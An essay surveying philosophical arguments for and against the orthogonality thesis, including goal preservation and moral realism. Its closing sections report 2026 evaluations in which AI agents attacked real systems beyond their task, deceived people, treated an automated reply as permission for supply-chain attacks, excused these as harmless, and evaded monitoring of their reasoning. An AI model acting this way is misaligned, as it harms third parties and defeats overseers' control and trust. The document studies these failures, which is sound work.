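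That answer overlooks that the program would know Müller and Cannon weren't talking about Go. Häggström's other answer is better. Suppose "negative utility" means more violations of the Ten Commandments, or less pleasure and more suffering in the world. The program can then agree that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström writes that its likely reaction is "Yes, but so what", because it wants to win at Go and has never cared about the commandments or about suffering.

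Dung argues more generally, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write better papers on ethics than anyone alive and give the right answer whenever asked what it ought to do. But if its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would have no motive to act on those answers. Müller and Cannon are therefore wrong to say that the thesis denies any connection between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. A machine could have every ability on their list and still keep its goal, as long as reflection gave it no motive to change.

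### Why a change of goal looks like a loss

Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether preserving forests would be a better goal, and predicts what will happen in each case.

| Choice | Paperclips made | Hectares of forest saved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Switch to preserving forests | 10,000 | 500 |

As in the thumbtack case, the AI judges both choices by the number of paperclips, and switching goals would result in 990,000 fewer. If it already wanted to preserve forests, it would prefer to switch, because switching would preserve 500 hectares and keeping its current goal would preserve none. But it doesn't want that yet, so it keeps its goal.

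Learning about ethics doesn't change this result. Suppose the maximiser becomes 99% sure that switching would be morally right. Switching will leave it with 10,000 paperclips whether or not the belief is true, so the expected utility of switching is 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 10,000. The belief makes no difference because the maximiser's utility doesn't depend on its truth.

Keeping a goal is nearly always useful for achieving it, so an agent has an instrumental reason to protect whatever final goal it has. This is the argument for goal preservation, which Miller and colleagues call goal integrity. Everitt and colleagues therefore list goal preservation, along with self-preservation, as something that agents with very different final goals will tend to want. In Dung's example, someone who wants their football team to win might join the other side if their goal changed, making their old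 team less likely to win. There are exceptions when other agents react to what an agent wants, as in the game with Alice.

People can recognise this reasoning in themselves. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their children, even if they knew they would be perfectly content afterwards, because they would judge the pill by what they care about now. The argument applies to good goals as well as bad ones, so a machine whose goal was to preserve forests would resist becoming a paperclip maximiser.

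### Why people change their ends

People often revise their goals. They leave careers they once lived for, convert to religions and give up ambitions their parents taught them. Müller and Cannon say that somebody brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and drop it. This is a difficulty for the view that a general intelligence would keep its goals, because it is unclear why a far more intelligent machine would be less able to revise them.

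Dung has two replies. The first is to treat people's final goals as their basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen. Nobody reasons their way out of wanting to breathe, so people wouldn't differ from the maximiser. On this view, the person brought up to count sand may have done it only to please their parents. But this reply makes nearly everything that people care about instrumental. It implies that somebody who spends years caring for a sick friend is really after something like food or comfort, which is hard to believe. Dung's second reply is that people and machines may differ, since the way that many AI systems are trained seems to fix their goals independently of how well they reason.

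Häggström thinks that people change their goals because they don't know what they want. They try one aim after another until something suits them, and other people can easily influence them along the way. A maximiser knows exactly what it wants, so he regards its rigidity as steadfastness, not as a failure to think. The closest human example he can find is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. This example is odd, because addicts often wish they wanted something else. His argument also leaves open whether a person who is unsure what to live for is confused or is facing a real question.

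### Uncertain and conflicting goals

An agent that is unsure about its goal can have a good reason to reflect. Suppose an agent wants to do whatever is most worthwhile. It thinks there is a 60% chance that this is making paperclips and a 40% chance that it is preserving forests. A year's work is worth 100 to it on the right project and nothing on the wrong one. If it starts on paperclips at once, its expected utility is 0.6 × 100 = 60. If it can settle the question first, and doing so reduces its utility by 10, it will choose the right project and its expected utility is 100 − 10 = 90. It therefore reflects, and there is a 40% chance that it will give up paperclips.

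Häggström would say that this agent's final goal never changed. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This is a fair description of the agent that wants to do whatever is worthwhile. But if a defender says the same of every agent that revises its goal, no example could count against the claim that final goals are stable. Häggström later conceded that his answer has "a bit of circularity to it", since it assumes that stable final goals of the relevant kind are possible.

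Conflict between goals causes a different problem. Müller and Cannon note that people often reflect when two of their goals clash and they must decide which matters more. Suppose an agent wants both paperclips and forests but has no fixed rate of exchange between them. Each goal gives it a reason to stop caring about the other. Forests, for example, take up land and attention that could go to making paperclips. The goal-preservation argument does not determine which goal the agent should judge by. A designer could prevent the problem by making each hectare of forest worth, say, 20 paperclips. Without such a rate, the agent has to find one or act inconsistently, and it may end up with a goal that nobody gave it.

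An agent may also discover that its goal made less sense than it seemed to. Totschnig (2019) argues that nobody can rule out an AI that is autonomous in the philosopher's sense, which excludes agents with a fixed, predetermined goal. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), he argues that a general AI may well change its final goal as it comes to understand the world better. Suppose villagers build a machine whose only goal is to please the spirits of their river, and the machine learns that there are no spirits. By its old standard, every future is now equally good. It might keep the river clean, comfort the villagers or shut itself down, and the argument for goal preservation doesn't favour any of these. A machine built to make paperclips is less likely to discover that its goal depends on something that doesn't exist.

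An agent could reflect on its goals in all these cases, but reflection would not necessarily lead it to good ones. An agent torn between cruelty and tenderness could resolve the conflict by dropping the tenderness. An agent that wanted whatever was most worthwhile would do better, provided that there was a right answer and it could find it. But that agent would already have a fairly good goal, which somebody would have to give it.

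### A question of timing

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but denies that instrumental rationality requires the agent to keep it. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the means to it. A paperclip maximiser that gives up its goal never does this. It makes paperclips as well as it can until it gives up the goal, and after that it no longer has the goal.

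This fits the rule that Finlay examined, which people can satisfy either by taking the means or by giving up the end. But the maximiser in the table decides by comparing expected utilities, and giving up its goal is one of the actions it compares. When it chooses, its goal is still to make paperclips, and giving up that goal leads to 990,000 fewer of them. By the expected utility rule, that choice is a mistake, whatever the agent wants afterwards. So the objection works if instrumental rationality is only a matter of taking the necessary means to one's present ends, but not if it includes choosing the best available action.

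Defenders might reply that an agent could have moral reasons to keep its goal, since an agent that thought killing was wrong would not want to turn itself into a killer. One of the paper's authors answers that this may be true, but that people who argue that every kind of agent would preserve its goals can't assume there are moral truths. In any case, the objection is about what rationality requires. If an agent can rationally abandon its goal, it can also rationally keep it, so the objection gives no reason to expect a clever machine to reform.

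### Whether the dispute is about words

Some of this disagreement comes from how intelligence is defined. *Unsocial Intelligence* uses the name "instrumentality thesis" for the common assumption that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has. The paper argues that this definition is optional because "intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept. Like "health", the word both describes and evaluates, so anyone who defines it must decide which behaviour is desirable.

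The definitions that the paper surveys differ widely. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by whether it outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves out unpaid work. Another proposal tests whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. A paperclip maximiser might do very well by either standard, but it would do badly by the paper's own alternative, which counts judging goals as part of intelligence. The paper presents the choice of definition as a question of whether people want a future with obedient machines or one with machines that help them decide what to pursue.

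That is a reason to build a certain kind of machine, but it does not show that every capable machine will be of that kind. Defining intelligence to include good judgement about goals makes a superintelligent paperclip maximiser a contradiction in terms. But a machine could still have all the other abilities, and it would be just as dangerous even if it were not called intelligent. Building machines that can dissent also carries some risk, because a machine with poor judgement might resist a good goal.

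The argument can be restated without the word "intelligence", using "planning" for the skill of predicting events and choosing means, and "judgement" for the ability to tell which goals are worth having. The orthogonality thesis then claims that great skill at planning can go with almost any final goal, which Müller and Cannon accept. The other claim becomes that a machine could escape human control if it planned well enough, with or without judgement. Two questions remain that don't depend on how "intelligence" is defined. Can a machine plan across the whole world without also acquiring judgement? And if it does acquire judgement, will it act on it?

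Müller and Cannon doubt that a purely instrumental intelligence could move from one frame to another, and they ask defenders to explain how it would. A plausible explanation is that it models more of the world and takes account of whatever affects its goal. A Go program, for example, would consider its power supply because the supply affects the game. Such a program may be very hard to build, but it doesn't seem to need an opinion about whether Go matters. Müller and Cannon suggest that there may be a continuum from strictly instrumental intelligence, through intelligence that can widen its frames to some extent, to intelligence that can consider goals without limit. A machine somewhere in the middle of this continuum could still be dangerous.

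### If there are moral truths

The second question, whether a machine would act on its judgement, has so far had the answer that it needs a motive. Some philosophers think that moral knowledge supplies one. Häggström sets out what would have to be true for this to make every superintelligence moral:

1. There are objective moral truths, which don't depend on what anybody thinks (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
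3. Any such agent that knows them is compelled to act on them (a strong form of motivational internalism).

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it is true, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser will find out that it shouldn't kill people for their atoms, and it will stop wanting to. The argument for goal preservation would then fail, because the agent could acquire a new motive without first checking whether that motive led to more paperclips. Häggström is sceptical, but he thinks the possibility deserves some probability.

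Many experts accept parts of the argument. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. They were more divided on internalism, with 41% for it and 45% against. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower. The survey had no question about whether people can know moral truths, but Dung says few philosophers now deny that they can.

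Someone who rejects moral realism might defend the orthogonality thesis by saying that no goal is really better than another, so there is nothing to discover by reflecting. Müller and Cannon object that people who warn about AI would then have to admit that extinction is a "risk" only by their own ethics, and that they couldn't discuss it with anyone who disagreed. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts that there are objective moral truths, but he still argues about ethics almost every day.

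Defenders of the thesis can accept moral realism, which conflicts with it only if moral knowledge always motivates. A realist who rejects that assumption, known as internalism, can hold that killing people for paperclips is objectively wrong and that a superintelligence would know this but might not care.

### The professor who does not care

Some internalists hold views too weak to support the objection. Many think that a moral judgement motivates people only if they are psychologically normal, or only if they are practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Others think that stronger desires can outweigh the motive, as Bostrom pointed out. Dung sets these weaker views aside and grants that, necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.

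He then asks what this implies about an amoralist, a person who understands moral theory very well and is unmoved by it. An example would be a professor of moral philosophy who gives students excellent advice about honesty but feels no inclination to be honest. Internalists usually allow that such a professor could exist, but they deny that the professor sincerely judges lying to be wrong. On one account, the professor uses "wrong" as if it were in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. On another, the professor isn't really competent with moral words.

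Dung concludes that internalism is a claim about when to call something a sincere moral judgement. It doesn't imply that learning more will motivate an agent to act morally. Every donor gives money, because that is what the word "donor" means, but it doesn't follow that a person who becomes very rich will give any away. Similarly, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply only what Dung says "is not comforting", that the superintelligence's statement wasn't a sincere moral judgement.

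### What a realist can answer

A realist can reply that the professor is missing some knowledge. Knowing that agony is bad may be more than knowing that people call it bad, just as knowing what red looks like is more than knowing which objects people call red. If so, a machine that could only report what people call bad would lack knowledge that ordinary people have. It wouldn't outperform them in every field, so by definition it wouldn't be a superintelligence. But this reply depends on how superintelligence is defined, since a colour-blind person with an instrument that measures wavelengths can sort paint as well as anyone. Arbital made a similar point about a machine that can predict people's moral judgements.

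The realist has a stronger argument from mathematics. A superintelligence would have to know calculus and that there are no married bachelors, and nobody discovers such truths by observation. If reasoning can reach these truths, it may reach moral ones too. The reasoner would then see that some things are not worth doing, much as a sensible person sees that it makes no difference whether a pain falls on a Tuesday. On this view, people have already used reason to overcome some of the desires evolution gave them, and a machine could do the same with the desires its makers gave it.

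This argument has two difficulties. First, a false moral view can be consistent, unlike the belief that 2 + 2 = 5, which would soon get a machine into trouble. A machine that removed every contradiction from its beliefs could therefore settle on a coherent but wrong set of moral views, depending on where it started. Second, even if Future-Tuesday-Indifference is irrational, a superb planner could still have it, as Bostrom assumes when he uses the example.

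The realist's best answer may be that a planner already responds to reasons that don't come from its goals. However much a paperclip maximiser wants a cheap alloy to be strong, it has to believe what the tests show. If seeing a reason can make it believe something regardless of what it wants, perhaps seeing a reason can also make it do something. Raz's view that people have a single capacity for recognising and responding to reasons would support this. But a maximiser that ignored the tests would end up with broken paperclips, while ignoring moral reasons might not lose it any, so a capacity that responded only to evidence would serve it just as well. The realist has to show that a mind able to respond to evidence must also be able to respond to moral reasons, and the fact that both involve reasons doesn't establish that.

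Realists can also make the more modest claim that a superintelligence would probably, but not necessarily, become good. Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Intelligence may have helped the others see through Nazi ideology. But many of the scientists who left Germany and Austria were Jewish and had reasons to leave that had nothing to do with moral insight. All of these scientists were also humans who had grown up caring about other people. The observation suggests that intelligence can help such people apply their values, but it is poor evidence about a mind that starts without those values.

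### What a moral machine might want

Even if the realist is right and every superintelligence will do what is objectively best, people might not survive. Bostrom considered the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which judges actions only by how much pleasure and suffering they cause. A superintelligence that acted on it would turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is surely not human brains. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine converts the other hundred billion or so galaxies, but a machine compelled to do exactly what was best couldn't accept it.

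Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that view. They say that if it were right, it would be odd to call extinction a risk. Dung agrees that people probably ought not to resist an outcome that really was morally best. Many readers will find this hard to accept, which gives them a reason to care about what moral views a machine holds as well as whether it holds any.

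Häggström also describes a possibility, which he credits to Armstrong, that a superintelligence would keep revising its goal until it reached one of a limited number of goals that it no longer wanted to change. This falls between the orthogonality thesis, under which almost any goal could be the last one, and the Tall Order, under which the only possible last goal is the one that morality prescribes. Christiano takes the possibility seriously. The goal the machine ended up with would depend on the goal it started with, so its makers would have to find out which starting goals lead to good ones.

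## Whether intelligence and values can be learned apart

Most present-day AI systems learn what they know, and any goals they have, from examples and rewards during training. Critics of the orthogonality thesis can therefore accept that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible and still argue that nobody is likely to train one, because a system that learns to think well will pick up certain values along the way.

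### What infants learn about other people

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), the philosopher Peter Railton explores the idea that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethics develop together. He describes ethical sensitivity as a reliable capacity to notice what matters ethically in a situation, such as that an action will hurt somebody, and to respond appropriately. If designers added this capacity to a finished intelligence, somebody could presumably remove it without making the machine less intelligent. Railton suggests that the two capacities may instead have a "root connection", so that removing one would seriously damage the other.

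Railton starts with infants, who have to predict the people around them because those people feed and protect them. By nine months, infants can work out a person's goal from their actions, and by about sixteen months they can relate means to goals. Later they grasp that other people want and believe different things. He compares this with the way foraging animals build maps that aren't centred on themselves. Children of three or four will question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or causes needless harm. Language models learned grammar from examples rather than lessons, and Railton thinks a machine might learn ethics from human interaction in a similar way.

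But understanding what other people want is different from caring whether they get it. A good poker player understands what the other players are thinking and uses that to win their money. Railton's own description of a machine that could empathise without feelings requires it both to model other people's states of mind and to give their goals "intrinsic weight" in its decisions.

Railton cites research on psychopaths as evidence that intelligence and values go together. The research finds that psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes for themselves and others, although films often portray them as supremely rational. They also struggle to stick to long-term plans. This is suggestive evidence about human beings, but a single disorder can damage two capacities even if neither depends on the other, just as a stroke can affect both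 speech and the right arm. Railton also acknowledges that people with Machiavellian personalities may be quite intelligent by conventional measures and do well for a long time by exploiting others.

His answer is that exploiting a community of inquirers is different from building one. He asks the reader to imagine self-driving cars that pool their data, and others that each use their own data to gain an advantage. Suppose ten cars have each recorded 1,000 hours of driving. Each can learn from 10,000 hours if they all share, but from only 1,000 if none of them do. A car that takes the others' data and withholds its own still has 10,000 hours, while the rest have 9,000. The group does best when every car shares, but a single cheat loses nothing unless the others find out and exclude it.

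A group can also share knowledge without having any ethics. Ten copies of a paperclip maximiser would pool everything they knew, because they would all be trying to maximise the same total number of paperclips. They could form an excellent research community without caring about anyone outside it.

Railton's hypothesis is about what is likely. As Dung points out, Railton doesn't claim that every way of building a superintelligence would make it moral. The hypothesis is encouraging because it suggests that machines able to solve a wide range of problems will also tend to be responsive to people's interests. It would be more encouraging if the evidence distinguished the ability to model other people from the tendency to care about them.

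### What a language model learns from text

Francis Heylighen argues more confidently in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, absorb human values along with human knowledge. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

Heylighen begins his argument with animals. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might poison it. The taste is both an evaluation and a prediction that the berry will make the animal ill. Similarly, an animal's eyesight picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background. Heylighen concludes that values act as "relevance filters", and that without them an intelligent agent would have far too much to think about.

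Heylighen illustrates the problem with chess. If a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, there are 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. A chatbot that writes a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible answers. No computer could examine them all and choose the best. Heylighen thinks that an agent that judged every possibility by its effect on one final goal would be paralysed, and that it needs a varied collection of values to decide what to ignore.

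Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, because chess programs play extremely well. They examine a tiny fraction of the possible games and estimate how likely each position is to lead to a win. These estimates act as a relevance filter, but they serve a single goal and involve no concern for anyone. A paperclip maximiser would need many more shortcuts, since it would have to deal with metal prices, storms and people. He may well be right that nobody could write all of this down as one formula, but the maximiser could still learn which things usually affect the number of paperclips and ignore the rest. Its filter would have to reflect some standard of what matters, but not necessarily a human one.

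The second half of Heylighen's argument is about language models. A model generates text by repeatedly selecting a plausible next word, or part of a word. If a text begins "Killing innocent people is", a plausible continuation is "wrong". Authors mostly write things their readers will find acceptable, so Heylighen expects plausible continuations to be morally acceptable. He thinks a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will never produce a design that uses human flesh as raw material, however intelligent the model is. Almost nothing in its training text would make that a plausible continuation, except perhaps commentaries on Bostrom's story.

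He also sees no reason why such a model would want power. Animals compete for food and mates, and evolution has given many of them a drive to dominate. People select AI systems for being useful, which he thinks makes them more likely to flatter their users than to overthrow them.

What counts as plausible depends on the context, however. Thrillers contain murder plots and history books describe coups, so a murder may be an entirely plausible way for a model to continue a thriller. Heylighen describes a model's values as "contextually invoked", and he imagines a model that tries to save a user's job by looking for material to blackmail the boss with. He also accepts that developers must train models to refuse requests for help with a bomb, and that users sometimes get round this training. If good values came inseparably with knowledge, developers wouldn't need to add such safeguards. His argument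 gives a reason to expect decent answers in ordinary conversations, but it is much weaker for unusual tasks that take many steps.

It also covers only machines that learn from human writing. As a commenter on *orthogonality is expensive* remarks, a smart industrial control system developed another way could still be dangerous.

### Values that change without converging

Jessica Taylor agrees that intelligence and values are hard to separate, but doesn't conclude that the values will be good. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor rejects Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which an odd goal adds no difficulty of its own to building an intelligent agent. Taylor also rejects the opposite view, that all final goals converge on one as intelligence increases. Taylor thinks the relationship is oblique, neither at right angles nor parallel, because greater intelligence tends to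 change an agent's values without making every agent's values the same.

Taylor argues that only very intelligent agents can come close to maximising expected utility, because the calculations are so hard in a complex world. Less intelligent agents have inconsistent preferences. As they become more intelligent, they tend to remove the inconsistencies, partly because other agents could exploit them. Someone with circular preferences among tea, coffee and cocoa might pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink they started with. To stop losing money, they have to give up at least one of these preferences, so becoming smarter changes what they want. But consistency doesn't determine which preference they should give up, and two people could settle on different favourite drinks.

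Taylor also argues that an agent's choices don't always reveal which part of its thinking is belief and which is value. Suppose machine A makes 100 paperclips if tomorrow is wet and none if it is dry, while machine B makes 60 if it is dry and none if it is wet. Two agents could both prefer machine A despite having different beliefs and values. One thinks rain is as likely as not and values all paperclips equally. The other thinks the chance of rain is two-thirds but values paperclips made on a wet day half as much as those made on a dry day.

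| Agent | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| Rain 1/2, all paperclips count fully | 1/2 × 100 = 50 | 1/2 × 60 = 30 |
| Rain 2/3, wet-day paperclips count half | 2/3 × 50 ≈ 33.3 | 1/3 × 60 = 20 |

The second agent's figures are two-thirds of the first agent's, and would be for any other machine they considered, so the two agents will always make the same choice. Taylor infers that if an agent's beliefs change as it becomes more intelligent, its values probably do too, though Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one about inconsistent preferences. It doesn't apply well to an agent whose designer stored its probabilities and utilities separately, because the designer could look them up. It is a more serious concern for a trained neural network, where nobody separated them.

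Taylor uses an algorithm called logical induction as a mathematical model of a reasoner with limited computing power. The algorithm estimates the probability of mathematical statements by running a kind of market in which many small programs bet on what will turn out to be provable. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so the algorithm can settle on different probabilities for them, and in that respect these probabilities resemble values. But they also shift as the algorithm makes them consistent with its other estimates, as beliefs do. If a designer represented an agent's goal in the same system, the goal could shift in the same way.

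A designer might keep the goal outside the market and use the market only to answer questions of fact. Taylor doubts that this would still work given enough computing power, because a program that searches through huge numbers of programs may find one with its own aims, which then takes over. That would be a serious engineering problem, but it would not make the result more moral, since the program that took over could have any goal.

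Finally, an agent defines its goals in terms of what it thinks exists, and learning may change what it thinks exists. For example, someone who believes that staying the same person means keeping the same atoms may change their idea of survival after learning from physics that atoms of one kind are interchangeable. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating old goals into new concepts, and suggests that paperclips may seem a natural thing to want only to minds of roughly human intelligence. The problem seems exaggerated for paperclips, because physicists who think of matter as fields and particles can still identify them. It is more persuasive for goals such as survival or happiness, where a new theory can leave people unsure what they were trying to protect.

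Taylor guesses, "very intuitively and roughly", that intelligence and values are only three degrees away from complete convergence, but admits it isn't clear what the number measures. Taylor also says the view doesn't imply that superintelligent machines will be morally good. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai observes that as long as mature superintelligences can end up with different values, only some of which people should want, aligning AI with human values matters as much as ever.

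### Competition between machines

The philosopher Nick Land, who inspired many of Taylor's ideas, does think that values converge. He holds that goals usually regarded as instrumental, such as survival, efficiency and acquiring resources, are the only final goals that matter in the long run, and that the most important of them is intelligence itself. He argues that nature produces final goals only by exaggerating instrumental ones, and that an AI devoted to improving its own intelligence will outcompete any AI that has to serve some other purpose.

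Writers who follow Land add that keeping a pointless goal takes extra work, because a paperclip maximiser has to keep translating everything it discovers into facts about paperclips, while a rival whose only goal is to become more intelligent doesn't.

The effect of a handicap depends on its size and on how long the competition lasts. Suppose a machine that values intelligence and a paperclip maximiser start out equal, but the first grows by 10% a year and the second by 9.5%. After a century the first is about 1.6 times as large as the second, and after a thousand years about 95 times as large. A small handicap could therefore decide a very long contest. But in Christiano's model of a single contest, a small handicap made little difference, and a maximiser that won early could stop any rivals from growing.

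Competition also doesn't always favour intelligence, as the success of bacteria shows. In the near future, companies and their customers will decide which AI systems survive by choosing the ones they find useful. Heylighen thinks this pressure produces helpful machines, whereas Land expects unrestrained competition to produce machines that want more intelligence and have no particular concern for people. If Land is right, the orthogonality thesis is a poor guide to the distant future, but that gives people no reason to feel safer.

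### Rewarding almost anything

Dung says that refuting the orthogonality thesis requires showing that an agent must have certain final goals to have, or to learn, certain problem-solving abilities. He thinks current AI research gives some reason to believe the opposite, because developers can use reinforcement learning to make a system excellent at collecting more or less any reward.

A program that plays video games for a badly chosen reward can very competently pursue something no sensible player would want. Such programs frequently find ways to earn points without playing the game as its designers intended. One might go round in circles forever, picking up points each time.

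Dung notes that this works only if the reward is not too rare. Suppose a system receives a reward only after making the right choice between two options 40 times in a row. If it starts by choosing at random, it will succeed about once in every trillion attempts, so it will have almost nothing to learn from. Developers would have to reward some of the earlier steps as well. This makes some goals harder to train than others, but the difficulty doesn't depend on whether the goal is good, and a 40-step rescue would be just as hard to teach.

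Dung leaves a more important question open. Nobody knows whether many different rewards could each produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. A system rewarded for playing a video game learns to play that game, and a system rewarded for making paperclips might learn a lot about wire and very little about law or medicine. If only a rich mixture of rewards can produce general ability, this will restrict the goals that a generally able system can have.

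Dung also assumes that the reward determines the system's goal. He defends this with a thin notion of a goal, in which saying that a system has a goal just describes a pattern in its behaviour. But a system can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training, as did the systems that kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. He accepts that his reasoning may not apply to systems trained without reinforcement learning, some of which may have no goals at all.

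Language models complicate this question because developers train them in stages. The models get most of their knowledge by predicting text, and reinforcement learning then shapes how they use it. This makes it easier to combine broad ability with a narrow reward, since the ability needn't come from the reward. But the model has already absorbed whatever values the text contained before reinforcement learning begins. The remaining question is whether those values still guide the model when it is trying hard to complete a difficult task.

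### Agents that went beyond their task

Several incidents in 2026 provide some evidence on this question. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a routine test of how well AI agents could solve hacking challenges. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the test consisted of 122 runs with seven models. The institute gave the agents internet access and switched off safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the models' capabilities. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real targets outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

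Some of these actions involved deceiving real people, which nobody had told the agents to do. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) quotes the institute's explanation that "deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". The challenge didn't settle how the agents should treat people who got in the way, just as the instruction to make paperclips didn't mention the neighbour's workshop.

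The incident counts against the prediction that a language model won't take unethical steps. The text these models learned from must have contained many condemnations of fraud. The missing safeguards help explain why nothing blocked the agents, but not why they tried to deceive anyone. Perhaps deception was a plausible next step in the middle of a hacking challenge.

At least part of this may have an innocent explanation. In a technical paper quoted by Simon Willison, the institute says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If the model thought it was playing a game, it was no more dishonest than a poker player who bluffs. The institute adds that the attempts failed and, as far as it knows, did no harm in the real world.

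Anthropic's own tests provide a case in which the model did know. The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but somebody had set up the test environment incorrectly. As Help Net Security describes it, the three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

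- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached real systems and continued its attack.
- Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then talked itself back into believing that it was in a simulation.
- The newest, an internal research prototype, concluded that the target was real and stopped, although Anthropic thought that it had already gone too far.

Opus 4.7 had the right belief and still acted badly, which defenders of the orthogonality thesis would expect to be possible. Railton might point instead to Mythos 5, which failed both to show restraint and to respond to the evidence. The prototype was the newest of the three and the most restrained. Three incidents are too few to establish a trend, especially since the models differed in training as well as ability.

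### An attack that nobody requested

On 28 September, the institute (AISI) also reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software that the target relies on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%.

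The institute tested Astra before its public release and again switched off the safeguards designed to block this kind of activity. The test ran in a simulation, so no live system was at risk. The institute considers the simulation the main limitation of its results, because Astra may have detected signs of it and behaved differently. It still thinks the model might attempt the same thing elsewhere.

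A more able model will complete more attacks even if it is no more willing to try. If Astra and Sol had each attempted an attack in half of their runs, and Astra had succeeded in 58% of its attempts and Sol in 13%, their completion rates would be close to the reported 29.2% and 6.3%. Greater ability can't be the whole explanation, because the institute also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate. But the difference between the two completion rates doesn't measure how much worse Astra's values are.

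Before the attacks, Astra often asked for permission, unlike the two older models. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The institute then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra justified this by claiming that the attack wasn't dangerous or wasn't forbidden.

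Critics are right that a model applies some standard to its choice of means when it considers whether an act is permitted and then argues that the act is harmless. But Astra's standard allowed it to accept a doubtful excuse, and it then successfully carried out a complicated attack. Whatever values an agent needs to plan at this level, they evidently don't have to be strong enough to prevent such an attack.

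OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* gives a very different picture, describing the model as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. A post by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports the figures behind one of OpenAI's comparisons.

| Model | Completed an unrequested attack in the institute's simulations | Went beyond the authorised target in OpenAI's test |
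|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 0% |

Both results may be correct, because a model that respects limits in one kind of test may ignore them in another, just as a person can be scrupulous about expenses and still lie to customers. OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that its new model is an improvement. The institute used earlier incidents to decide what to look for, so its tests concentrated on a kind of failure it already had reason to expect. Someone who saw only the first column might conclude that models behave worse as they become more capable, and someone who saw only the second might conclude the opposite.

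These tests can't establish that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, partly because the agents were working on tasks that people had given them, and the results don't show what final goals they had, if any. The tests do count against the idea that any system that becomes a skilled planner will also become reliably considerate in its choice of means. They show that present training methods don't guarantee this restraint, but a rate measured with the safeguards switched off isn't an estimate of how often a model will do harm in ordinary use.

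Results from a newer model make such rates harder to interpret. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of its two most capable released models for cybersecurity, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment. If greater skill reliably brought better values, one would expect some improvement. But OpenAI also found that the newer model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. A good score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned to respect people's limits or to recognise tests.
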